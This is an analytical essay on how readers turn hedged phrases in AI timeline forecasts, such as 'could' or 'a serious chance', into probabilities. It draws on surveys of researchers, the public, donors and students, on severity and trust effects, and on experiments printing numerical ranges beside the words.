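The argument for concreteness justifies putting dates in the story, but the team could have done that under a title without a year. The year in the title mainly drew attention. Readers who took it as the authors' expected date were about a year too early for Kokotajlo and four years too early for Lifland, but they made a larger error if they thought the authors were confident.

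### What the authors forecast next

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update shortened its timelines for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened them slightly more. It estimated that AI had been progressing at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

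The model's estimated chance of an automated coder was 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The AI Futures Project said that these forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. It admitted that it had not made this clear before and that some authors had been making different assumptions. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's 60% but thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would delay the automated coder beyond January 2030. That reader's own forecast should be 45%. A journalist who reported the 60% without the assumption of no slowdown would overstate Halstead's forecast.

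AI 2027's two best-known authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, still disagree. A reader of the update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was less than two and a half years away, yet his forecasts and Lifland's had not converged. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Beginning a sentence about dates with "AI 2027's authors expect…" is therefore risky, even though by November they agreed on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

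The year in the title of the group's next big essay, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a goal rather than a forecast. The essay proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Anyone who compared the two titles could conclude that the group's timelines had lengthened by 13 years. Companies also name years as goals. Altman has called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" of OpenAI, and added that the company might totally fail to meet it.

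### "How likely by then?" and "When is it 50% likely?"

A researcher can ask about someone's AI timeline by naming a year and asking for a probability, or by naming a probability and asking for a year. A person with a complete forecast in mind would give consistent answers to both questions. Most people have no such forecast until someone asks, and their answers depend partly on which question they get.

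Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked both kinds of question in May 2024. They surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about when an AI with subjective experience, one that can feel and perceive, would exist. This is a different event from AGI, but the method is the same. Each person answered only one kind of question, and these were the median answers:

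| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely by 2034? | 25% | 30% |
| How likely by 2100? | 70% | 60% |
| By what year is it 10% likely? | 2030 | 2030 |
| By what year is it 50% likely? | 2050 | 2050 |
| By what year is it 90% likely? | 2100 | 2075 |

Researchers asked for the probability by 2100 said 70%, while those asked when the probability would reach 90% said 2100. The gap was wider among the public, who gave 2075 as the year for 90% when asked for years, but a probability of only 60% by 2100 when asked for probabilities. A straight line between the researchers' probabilities for 2034 and 2100 reaches 50% at about 2070, two decades later than the year the other researchers gave for 50%.

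One cause is probably that people who had to name a year could not answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. When asked separately for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, researchers gave a median answer of 10% and the public gave 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't truthfully name a year by which the event is 90% likely, so they have to make one up or ignore part of what they believe.

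When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of question in the year at which the curves reached 50%. The clearest mismatch is at late dates, where "never" matters most. For AGI, though, Sarma and colleagues put the effect of framing at 10 to 15 years in their review.

An organisation that quotes such a survey can therefore accurately write either "researchers see a one-in-four chance by 2034" or "researchers think it as likely as not by 2050". The first draws attention to a date ten years after the survey, and the second to a date 26 years after it.

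### Late 2026: numbers and dates for different events

Timelines are hard to compare even when they include dates, as forecasts from November 2026 show. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks later Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave longer timelines. The table lists their forecasts with one that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the same month.

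| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Expected, no number |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected, no number |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |

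Patel's date of 2030 is for what AI will be able to do, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because AI could match every expert years before it had taken over all the work.

Erdil's two forecasts also look inconsistent if readers think they describe one event. A 20% chance before 2029 is about 10% a year, and at that rate the chance would reach 50% in 2033, not 2040. The difference makes sense when readers separate the events, because an intelligence explosion is only one possible route to full automation, and work could take years to change after it.

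The same care applies to one person's forecasts over time. Patel had earlier given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role. The later forecast of 2030 is for AI that matches the best experts in every field, so the difference between the dates does not show that Patel's timeline shortened by two years.

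## How severity, prior belief and trust change the number a reader hears

Two people can read "AGI could arrive by the end of 2030", agree on the date and on what AGI is, and still infer different probabilities. One may expect AGI to be a catastrophe and the other a useful product. They may also have started with different forecasts, or disagree about whether the writer has a financial motive. Most of the surveys described so far left these factors out because they showed people a phrase with no sentence around it. People agree more about a phrase on its own than about the same phrase in a context such as a political forecast, so these surveys probably understate how much readers of an AI timeline disagree.

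### Worse outcomes sound more likely

Psychologists knew by 1990 that the number people attach to a phrase depends on the event it describes. They attributed this to the event's *base rate*, which is how often such events happen. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) showed that severity matters too. People tend to hear a higher probability in the same phrase when the outcome is worse, which is called the *severity effect*.

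Severity is hard to study by itself because severe events tend to be rarer than minor ones. Rarity lowers the number people hear and severity raises it, so comparing a brain tumour with a cold tests both at once. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. In one such experiment, people read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They gave the phrase a higher number when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island.

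Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, compared two conditions that are about equally common in France, insomnia and deafness, each with an incidence of about 4%. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. The participants rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched what the doctor thought. On average, the best match was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

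That gap of eight percentage points is small compared with the differences between individuals, since the standard deviation was over 30 points in both conditions. Everyone in the final sample also thought deafness was worse than insomnia, because the researchers had excluded the 131 people who thought the opposite. Readers of an AI timeline agree less about whether the outcome is bad. "AGI could arrive by 2030" doesn't describe AGI as bad, and someone who expects it to cure diseases has no reason to infer a higher number. The same sentence may well sound more probable below a paragraph about human extinction.

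### Costly mistakes and tactful doctors

The severity effect may arise because some mistakes do more harm than others. People who underestimate the chance of a flood can lose their homes, which is worse than wasting an afternoon moving furniture because they overestimated it. Anyone unsure what a phrase means therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of the range they consider possible.

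Suppose each point of underestimation does harm *u* and each point of overestimation does harm *o*. The best estimate, meaning the one with the lowest expected harm, has a share *u*/(*u* + *o*) of the reader's probability below it. If a reader thinks "could" might mean anything from 10% to 70%, all equally likely, and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best estimate is 40%. If underestimating is three times as harmful, the best estimate is 55%, because three-quarters of the range lies below it. The 55% partly reflects a decision about how careful to be, so it is no longer purely a guess at what the writer meant, even though the reader understands the word.

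Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the effect to politeness instead. People often use probability words to soften something unpleasant. If someone says your bad breath is "possibly" the reason people avoid you, you don't conclude that they are unsure. A patient who thinks a doctor is being tactful will assume the real probability is higher than the word suggests.

To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked their participants whether the doctor had said "possibly" out of uncertainty or out of tact.

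| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability among those people | 71% | 74% |
| Best-matching probability among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |

People who gave the same explanation for the doctor's wording heard similar probabilities for the two conditions. Among the 295 who thought the doctor was unsure about both, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. If only 17% of participants had thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, the overall average for deafness would have been about 58%, slightly below the average for insomnia. The additional participants who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness can therefore account for the whole severity effect in this experiment.

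Reading the doctor as tactful may not have caused participants to give higher probabilities for deafness. They gave their probabilities first and explained the doctor's wording afterwards, so some who had already chosen a high number may have picked "tactful" to make sense of it. Politeness also doesn't explain the island result well, since a statement about sea levels doesn't break bad news to a patient.

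The strength of the severity effect in AI timeline messaging should depend on its cause. If the cause is politeness, the effect should be weak on a web page written for thousands of strangers, because the writers aren't trying to spare anyone's feelings. Readers may still think that an organisation is playing down its fears to avoid looking alarmist. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, describe earlier experiments in which listeners heard a higher probability if they thought the speaker was being polite or cautious. If the cause is the harm a mistake could do, the effect should appear in any reader who thinks they have a lot to lose.

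### Whether speakers really soften bad news

Listeners who adjust upwards get closer to the truth only if the speaker has softened the message. Sirota and Juanchich asked 132 Americans to tell an imaginary friend about a 50% chance that the friend's second-hand car would break down, and a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. Participants chose from seven expressions, from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason. In about 42% of cases, they said they wanted to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong.

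In the car and shares results combined, these tactful or cautious speakers chose too weak a phrase 41% of the time and too strong a phrase 34% of the time. Speakers who simply wanted to convey the probability chose too strong a phrase 35% of the time and too weak a phrase only 10% of the time. Overall, exaggeration was more common than softening. A listener who always assumes that speakers tone down bad news will often correct for softening that didn't happen.

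Weather warnings resemble an AI safety organisation's publications more than chats between friends do. In two studies, British psychologists and Southeast Asian weather agencies told weather professionals the numerical chance that heavy rain would have a particular effect. The participants then placed a warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. They could mark an effect as severe without changing its likelihood, so they didn't need to exaggerate the likelihood to get attention.

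Many participants chose higher likelihood levels for more severe effects even when the stated chances were the same. In the first study, with 150 participants, those in the Philippines did this but those in Indonesia did not. In the second, with 213 participants from four countries, the pattern was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. The results for Indonesia and the Philippines reversed between the studies, so the effect may be less dependable than the overall result suggests. But in every country, participants tended to give a higher likelihood to effects they themselves rated as more severe.

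When the researchers asked participants to choose between a warning with a raised likelihood and one without, only 17–32% in each country chose the raised one. Yet when the same people translated warnings into percentages, they again tended to give higher numbers for severe effects. Severity can therefore raise the probability twice, first when the speaker chooses the word and again when the reader interprets it.

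An AI safety writer could use a stronger probability phrase for a more serious event without noticing. Someone who would call a 30% chance of a delayed product launch "unlikely" may write that AGI "could well" arrive, although the probability is the same. Some of this is reasonable. A forecaster may call a 40% chance of a severe flood "high" because severe floods are rarer than minor ones and 40% is far above the normal rate. Readers who don't know the normal rate can't take that into account.

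### What the reader already believes

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, tested how much an event's base rate, or how common it is, changes the number people attach to a phrase. In their first experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted phrases about medical situations. In the second, students read pairs of forecasts on similar subjects that differed only in how probable a separate group had judged the event to be beforehand. Participants gave "possible" and stronger terms much higher numbers when the event was more common, but their numbers for weaker terms such as "rarely" changed much less. The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the phrase's usual meaning and the base rate.

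If *m* is the usual meaning, *b* the base rate and *w* the weight the reader gives to the word, the received probability is roughly

*r* = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

AGI has never arrived, so readers have no base rate and must rely on their prior beliefs. Suppose they give the word and their prior belief equal weight, and normally take "could" to mean 40%, the average in Kucharski's quiz. A sceptic who had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 4% will then read "could" as 22%, and an enthusiast who had put it at 60% will read it as 50%. If the writer means 30%, the sceptic's reading is 8 points too low and the enthusiast's is 20 points too high. Readings of "unlikely" should vary less with prior belief, if it behaves like the other weak terms.

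Using prior belief in this way is often sensible. Someone who hears that it "might" snow assumes a smaller chance in July than in January, because the speaker also knows that snow is rarer in July. This fails when the speaker and listener disagree about what is normal. A sceptic who assumes that everyone, including the writer, regards AGI by 2030 as far-fetched may take "could" to mean a very small chance, even though the writer may have published the sentence because they disagree.

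Political views can also affect how people read a probability phrase, because vague wording leaves room for the interpretation that suits them. When researchers asked members of the public to interpret the IPCC's phrases, the answers varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

In an accounting experiment, Piercey (2009), *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, found that people with a reason to prefer one conclusion made more biased assessments in words than in numbers, yet their verbal assessments seemed more justifiable. Piercey's explanation is that a person who has called something "somewhat possible" can later claim to have meant something else. Piercey studied people's own assessments, not how they read other people's, but a reader could use the same freedom. A sceptic could more easily take "a serious chance" than "30%" as an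 admission that nobody knows, and someone hoping to work in AI safety could more easily take it as confirmation that the job is urgent.

Even a precise number can feel larger or smaller depending on its context. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) gave people numerical forecasts from experts and then asked how certain the events seemed, using scales without numbers. The answers changed with the context, partly because of how well the event fitted people's idea of what typically happens in such a setting. This fit could matter separately from how common they thought the event was. The severity effect also occurs with percentages and ratios. A reader may correctly report that a charity puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and still feel that it is almost certain or almost impossible.

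### When the speaker wants something

The effects of prior belief and severity described so far assume that readers think the speaker is sincere. Readers know that an organisation asking for donations or recruits has a reason to make its cause sound urgent, and its choice of words may remind them of this. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. A reader told that there is "a serious chance" of something may therefore understand that they are being urged to act, but learn much less about how likely it is.

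In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested how a speaker's motives affect communication about probability. They paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and sent a message about it to the receiver, who used it to guess the chance. Some senders earned more if the guess was accurate, some if it was high and some if it was low. Half the senders wrote a number, chose a word such as "probable" from a list of 13, and said which of the two they would rather send.

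Of the senders rewarded for accuracy, 14% preferred the word. Rewarding senders for pushing the guess up or down raised that share by 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, academic researchers described their findings to policymakers, and a similar reward raised the preference for words by 29 points, from 13%.

Words let senders exaggerate without quite lying. When senders had a reason to mislead, about three-quarters of their numbers went no more than three points beyond the truth in the profitable direction. But among senders who preferred to use words, the gap between those who wanted a high guess and those who wanted a low one was 10.5 points wider in their words than in their numbers. Senders also used words more often when the truth didn't suit them.

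The senders' messages swayed receivers, who guessed 22.7 points higher when their sender wanted a high guess than when their sender wanted a low one. Half of the receivers knew what their sender wanted, but even they did not adjust for it enough. Those whose senders wanted a high guess would have done better if they had lowered every guess they made.

This makes it doubtful that distrust protects readers from exaggeration. If an AI charity slanted its wording as much as these senders did, its readers would probably discount its claims too little. But charity staff may sincerely believe the danger is urgent, and unlike the senders, they have a reputation to lose. If the charity hasn't slanted its wording at all, even a small discount will make readers think it is less worried than it is. Thaler and colleagues studied coloured balls and research findings, not AI, so their results can't show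 how large the discount on an AI timeline would be.

Nor does a preference for words prove that a writer is exaggerating, since some senders preferred them even when they were paid for accuracy.

### One reader, pulled both ways

Suppose a charity believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and writes on its donations page that AGI "could" arrive by then. A hypothetical reader would normally take "could" to mean 40%. Fear of AGI adds eight points, the same as the gap between readings of a probability word for deafness and for insomnia. The reader also suspects that charities choose words about ten points too strong, and subtracts ten. The reader ends up at 38%, still eight points above the charity's estimate.

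In general, if *m* is what the phrase normally means to the reader, *s* is the amount added for severity, *d* the discount for distrust and *p* the intended probability, then the shift for this reader is

*m* + *s* − *d* − *p*

Here *m* − *p* is 10 points, so the sentence overstates the charity's view if the discount is less than *s* + 10, and understates it if the discount is more. Theory says that fear should push the number up and suspicion should push it down, but it doesn't say by how much. The table shows what the reader would hear under some other assumptions:

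| Added for severity | Discount of 5 points | Discount of 10 points | Discount of 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 38% | 33% | 18% |
| 8 points | 43% | 38% | 23% |
| 15 points | 50% | 45% | 30% |

These combinations, none of them absurd, give numbers from 12 points too low to 20 points too high. Prior belief would widen that range.

The adjustments for severity and trust may not be independent. A fundraiser gains more from exaggerating a grave danger, so a more frightening claim can also attract more suspicion. How the two adjustments combine depends on why severity affects the number. If readers assume the charity is being polite, they think it is understating the danger and can hardly also think it is exaggerating. If readers are responding to the consequences of a mistake, they can suspect exaggeration and still choose a high number to be safe.

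A distrustful reader may also disbelieve the charity without lowering the number they think it means. Such a reader could conclude that the charity puts AGI by the end of 2030 at 48%, decide that the charity is wrong, and settle on 15%. They would then overestimate the charity's actual forecast of 30% by 18 points, and still think AGI by that date is half as likely as the charity does.

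## What is known about donors, students and the public

Research on AI timelines has mostly measured what people expect from AI, not what they think a writer expects. Much of it comes from surveys of the general public, and in one experiment researchers varied the date in a warning. Very little of it covers donors or students as separate groups, though they are the people AI safety organisations most want to reach.

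### A warning dated 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no date. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced, each version said experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for various policies.

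The 2026 and 2060 groups gave answers much less than about 34 years apart, so readers did not simply adopt the date they were given. People who read a forecast thought automation might come somewhat sooner, but Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about it are "stubborn". According to their abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three dated groups, they found that reading any forecast increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

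Only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found a distant date more credible than an imminent one. This is puzzling because the worry was about losing work within the next decade, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, and someone who believed the 2060 date would have had little reason to worry that soon. If credibility is the explanation, the later date must have made the whole warning more believable, and readers must then have ignored the date itself.

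The result could also be due to chance. If none of the texts has any effect, comparing three groups with a control group at the usual significance threshold still has up to about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Menon and Zhang also measured several other outcomes, which made a false positive more likely.

The experiment is some evidence that readers do not automatically accept the year a warning names. It is not conclusive, because participants estimated when jobs would be automated, not when the AI would arrive. A nurse could believe that AI will be able to do a nurse's work in 2026 and still expect hospitals to take another 20 years to use it.

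Menon and Zhang's study provides much less evidence about hedging, because they varied the date and not the strength of the claim. According to the university's description, all three dated versions said that AI "could" replace workers, so no group read that it "will", or that there was a 30% chance. Participants also didn't report what probability they thought the experts had in mind. Someone who thought the experts were 90% sure and dismissed them would have given much the same answers as someone who thought the experts saw a small chance and agreed.

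Zhang had already found, in three experiments summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), that raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. But in *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on jobs, and their concern fell. How people responded depended on their prior beliefs.

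### What people expected before any appeal reached them

Survey estimates of when the public expects advanced AI vary widely. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed a representative sample of US adults. The median answer was two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level" AI and superintelligence, according to its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032, about nine years away.

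AIMS did not define any of these terms for respondents. Respondents expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI, which suggests that many didn't see the three as successive stages. Their answers also weren't clearly out of line with the forecasters', since the forecast date on another Metaculus question, about a weaker form of AGI, was 2026.

For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take a survey and received 1,026 responses between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and whether it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

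| Expected arrival | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

The median Swedish respondent expected that AI would never do every job as well as humans, but among those who gave a period, the median was 11 to 15 years. Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise the expected date for AGI as beyond 20 years, though only 5.4% of respondents chose that answer. The same public can look relaxed or expectant depending on whether the median includes people who say "never".

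The question also forced people to choose between "will" and "will not". A respondent who gave such AI a 40% chance would reasonably have chosen "will not", the same answer as someone who thinks it impossible. So the 71.6% doesn't show how many Swedes would be surprised by a sentence like "there is a serious chance of AGI by 2030".

Wording probably explains some of the gap between the two countries. "All types of jobs" is a demanding standard, and Fors Connolly and colleagues note that it resembles the question about full automation, to which AI researchers' median answer was 2116. An American who read "AGI" without a definition could have had something much less capable in mind.

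Surveys of Americans can differ by decades on when AI will be able to feel. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked US adults for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be 50% likely, and the median answer was 2050. It would be unwise to design an appeal around either number as "what the public expects".

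Newer surveys mostly ask about particular abilities or about jobs, which makes the answers easier to interpret but harder to compare with an AGI timeline. In an Anthropic survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey took place in August 2026 and covered 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff. The summary also reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

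Many members of the public expect rapid change. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Such advances need not mean AGI, since in the researchers' "moderate" scenario AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs but does not outperform people at most tasks.

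Many Americans also take the risk of AI job losses seriously. The 68% in Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) expected those losses within the next ten years. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Neither figure is an AGI timeline, because AI could eliminate many jobs without matching people at most intellectual work. But readers with these expectations are unlikely to find a claim of fast progress absurd.

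### When a hedge makes AGI seem further away

People who already expect AGI very soon may think it is further off after reading a hedged sentence. Suppose a writer who thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 writes that it "could" arrive by then. Suppose also that every reader takes this to mean 40%, the average for "could happen" in Kucharski's quiz, and then settles halfway between 40% and their own earlier estimate. The last column shows where they would have settled if they had understood that the writer meant 30%.

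| Reader's own estimate beforehand | After hearing 40% | After hearing the intended 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 23% | 18% |
| 34% | 37% | 32% |
| 80% | 60% | 55% |

All three readers took the sentence to mean a probability ten points higher than the writer intended, which left their estimates of AGI by 2030 five points higher than a correct reading would have. The reader who started at 80% still lowered their estimate, so a researcher who measured only that change might wrongly conclude that the sentence had understated the danger.

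The misunderstanding reverses the effect on the reader who started at 34%. Hearing 40% makes this reader slightly more worried, while hearing 30% would have been slightly reassuring.

Real readers would differ in the number they hear and in how much weight they give the writer's opinion, and Menon and Zhang's results suggest that many would give it very little. But the example shows why researchers studying hedging need to ask people what they think the writer believes as well as what they believe themselves. If researchers ask only for people's own forecasts, they will confuse misunderstanding, disagreement and persuasion.

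### The missing study

No published study appears to have asked donors or students to translate phrases about AI timelines into numbers. Kucharski's respondents saw the phrase "could happen" with no event attached. Menon and Zhang's respondents saw an event and a date, but gave no probability for the experts' view. The public surveys did not give respondents a message to interpret.

An AI safety organisation could fill much of this gap cheaply. It could show newsletter subscribers a sentence from its own website, ask what chance they think the organisation gives AGI by the end of 2030, and ask its staff what chance they meant. The difference between the two groups' average answers would be the shift between intended and perceived meaning for that audience. It would be better to ask people before they apply for a job or donate, because those who do may be the ones who took the sentence to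 imply the highest chance.

Until someone does this, any estimate for donors or students has to come from people who resemble them in some respects.

### Students: plenty of laboratories, no recruits

Students have taken part in much of the research on probability words. They made up most of Budescu and colleagues' Illinois volunteers and all of the participants in several experiments on "possible". In one respect, this makes the evidence about students better than the evidence about donors. Mosteller and Youtz found that the average meaning of most expressions varied only modestly between groups, so there is no strong reason to think students at an AI safety talk use "likely" very differently from students in a psychology laboratory.

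However, a student who misreads a sentence about AGI may leave a degree, whereas nothing is at stake for a volunteer reading about a laptop battery. A student thinking of leaving has more reason to read carefully for the writer's actual forecast, but also more reason to choose a high number to be safe.

Students who read recruitment pages usually do so by choice. Some already worry about AI, and others will have heard about it from friends who do. Laboratory studies recruit people for reasons unrelated to AI, so they can show roughly what a probability phrase means to students in general, but not what it means to the few considering a career in AI. Kucharski's much larger quiz doesn't help here, since it had few respondents under 25.

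Laboratory studies do not usually follow what participants do afterwards. A student who thinks "a serious chance" means 60% might change career, read another article or forget about it. Menon and Zhang found that reading a forecast could raise concern without changing policy preferences. The same may well be true of career plans, although changing career demands much more of someone than supporting a policy in a survey.

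### Donors: the nearest thing is an investor

The closest evidence on donors comes from four experiments, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, in which people read a hypothetical financial expert's forecast, drew inferences and made a decision. The forecast gave the probability either in words or as a number. When the probability was low, participants interpreted the words more pessimistically than the equivalent number.

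The researchers attributed this to directionality, since the low-probability words pointed away from the outcome and the numbers pointed towards it. At high probabilities, both pointed towards the outcome, so the mismatch disappeared. Participants also inferred a recommendation from the direction of the forecast, and those inferences helped explain their decisions.

This suggests that a donor who reads that AGI by 2030 is "unlikely" could conclude that a charity's work can wait, even though they might have concluded the opposite if the same forecast had been written as "a 25% chance". The researchers randomly assigned the forecast's format but presumably not the recommendation that people inferred from it, so the role of those inferences is less certain than the effect of the format.

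The experiments don't show that fundraising language exaggerates. Fundraisers rarely say that AGI is "unlikely". They prefer "could" and "a serious chance", which, like a percentage, draw attention to the possibility that AGI will arrive. If the researchers' explanation is right, replacing such a phrase with a number should do little to shift a donor's attention away from that possibility. Whether it would lower the probability the donor has in mind depends on how large a chance the donor thinks "serious" means.

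An investor who misunderstands a forecast may find out by losing money, but a donor to AI safety may never learn whether the gift was worthwhile, and so has less opportunity to correct a misreading through experience. A donor's decision also depends on how much they think the charity can do. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving may give more than someone who thinks the chance is 40%, if the first donor believes the charity can do more about it.

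Donors probably differ in how much they rely on a charity's wording. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which respondents put probabilities on three scenarios for AI progress. A funder that commissions numerical forecasts is unlikely to rely on the word "plausible" on a charity's website, but someone who gives $50 after reading an email usually has only that email to go on. If hedged wording misleads donors, it probably misleads small donors more, though nobody seems to have compared them with large ones.

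### Does practice with forecasts help?

There is little sign that expertise with numerical forecasts removes the ambiguity of probability phrases. Statisticians in the Dutch survey also disagreed about what the phrases meant, the NATO officers who knew Kent's scale did not use it, and the IPCC's table helped the Illinois volunteers only slightly.

Evidence on general education is thinner. Kucharski found that people's readings of the phrases varied somewhat with education. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant correlation between education and the dates that Swedes expected for any of six AI developments. Those dates are people's own forecasts, so they can't show whether graduates interpret a writer's words more accurately. Swedes who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, but the correlation was weak (0.14) and didn't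 appear for AI that does every job.

In the Anthropic survey, staff expected much more from AI than the public did. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. The groups seemed to reason alike from different starting points. Insiders and newcomers might likewise differ less in how they read probability phrases such as "could" than in the prior beliefs they combine them with.

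Experienced readers may ask better questions. Someone used to forecasting will notice how much "a serious chance this decade" leaves out, and may look for the missing details before acting. They may also have seen the writer's percentages in a podcast or forum post, and so know what "a serious chance" means on the website they are reading. A newcomer wouldn't have that context, even with a statistics degree.

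## Putting numbers beside the words

A writer can help newcomers by printing a percentage next to a probability phrase. Psychologists have mostly tested this with official scales, where the brackets contain the range that defines the phrase.

The largest test is the international survey mentioned earlier, which Budescu and three colleagues ran in 24 countries and published in 2014. Everyone read eight sentences from IPCC reports. One group also got the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These are the shares of estimates that matched the official meaning:

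| Phrase | With the table | With the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 27% to 40%. Printing the range helped most with the two extreme phrases and brought readings in different languages closer together. But most answers were still wrong, even with the range printed. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that respondents may have let their own judgement of the event influence their answers, as readers do with words alone.

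*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reported much higher scores among 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. The sentences came from US intelligence reports, and the definitions came from the US ICD 203 scale. Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the report writers meant by each phrase.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
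|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up failed partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those who had the link clicked on it, usually for two of the eight sentences. Even among people who used them, the average overlap was only 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up. A charity that explains its probability words on a separate page will probably help few readers by doing so.

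### Why the scores differ

The 66% and the 40% measure different things. Wintle and colleagues took the range between a participant's lowest and highest estimates and compared it with the official one:

overlap = width the two ranges share ÷ width of the span that covers both

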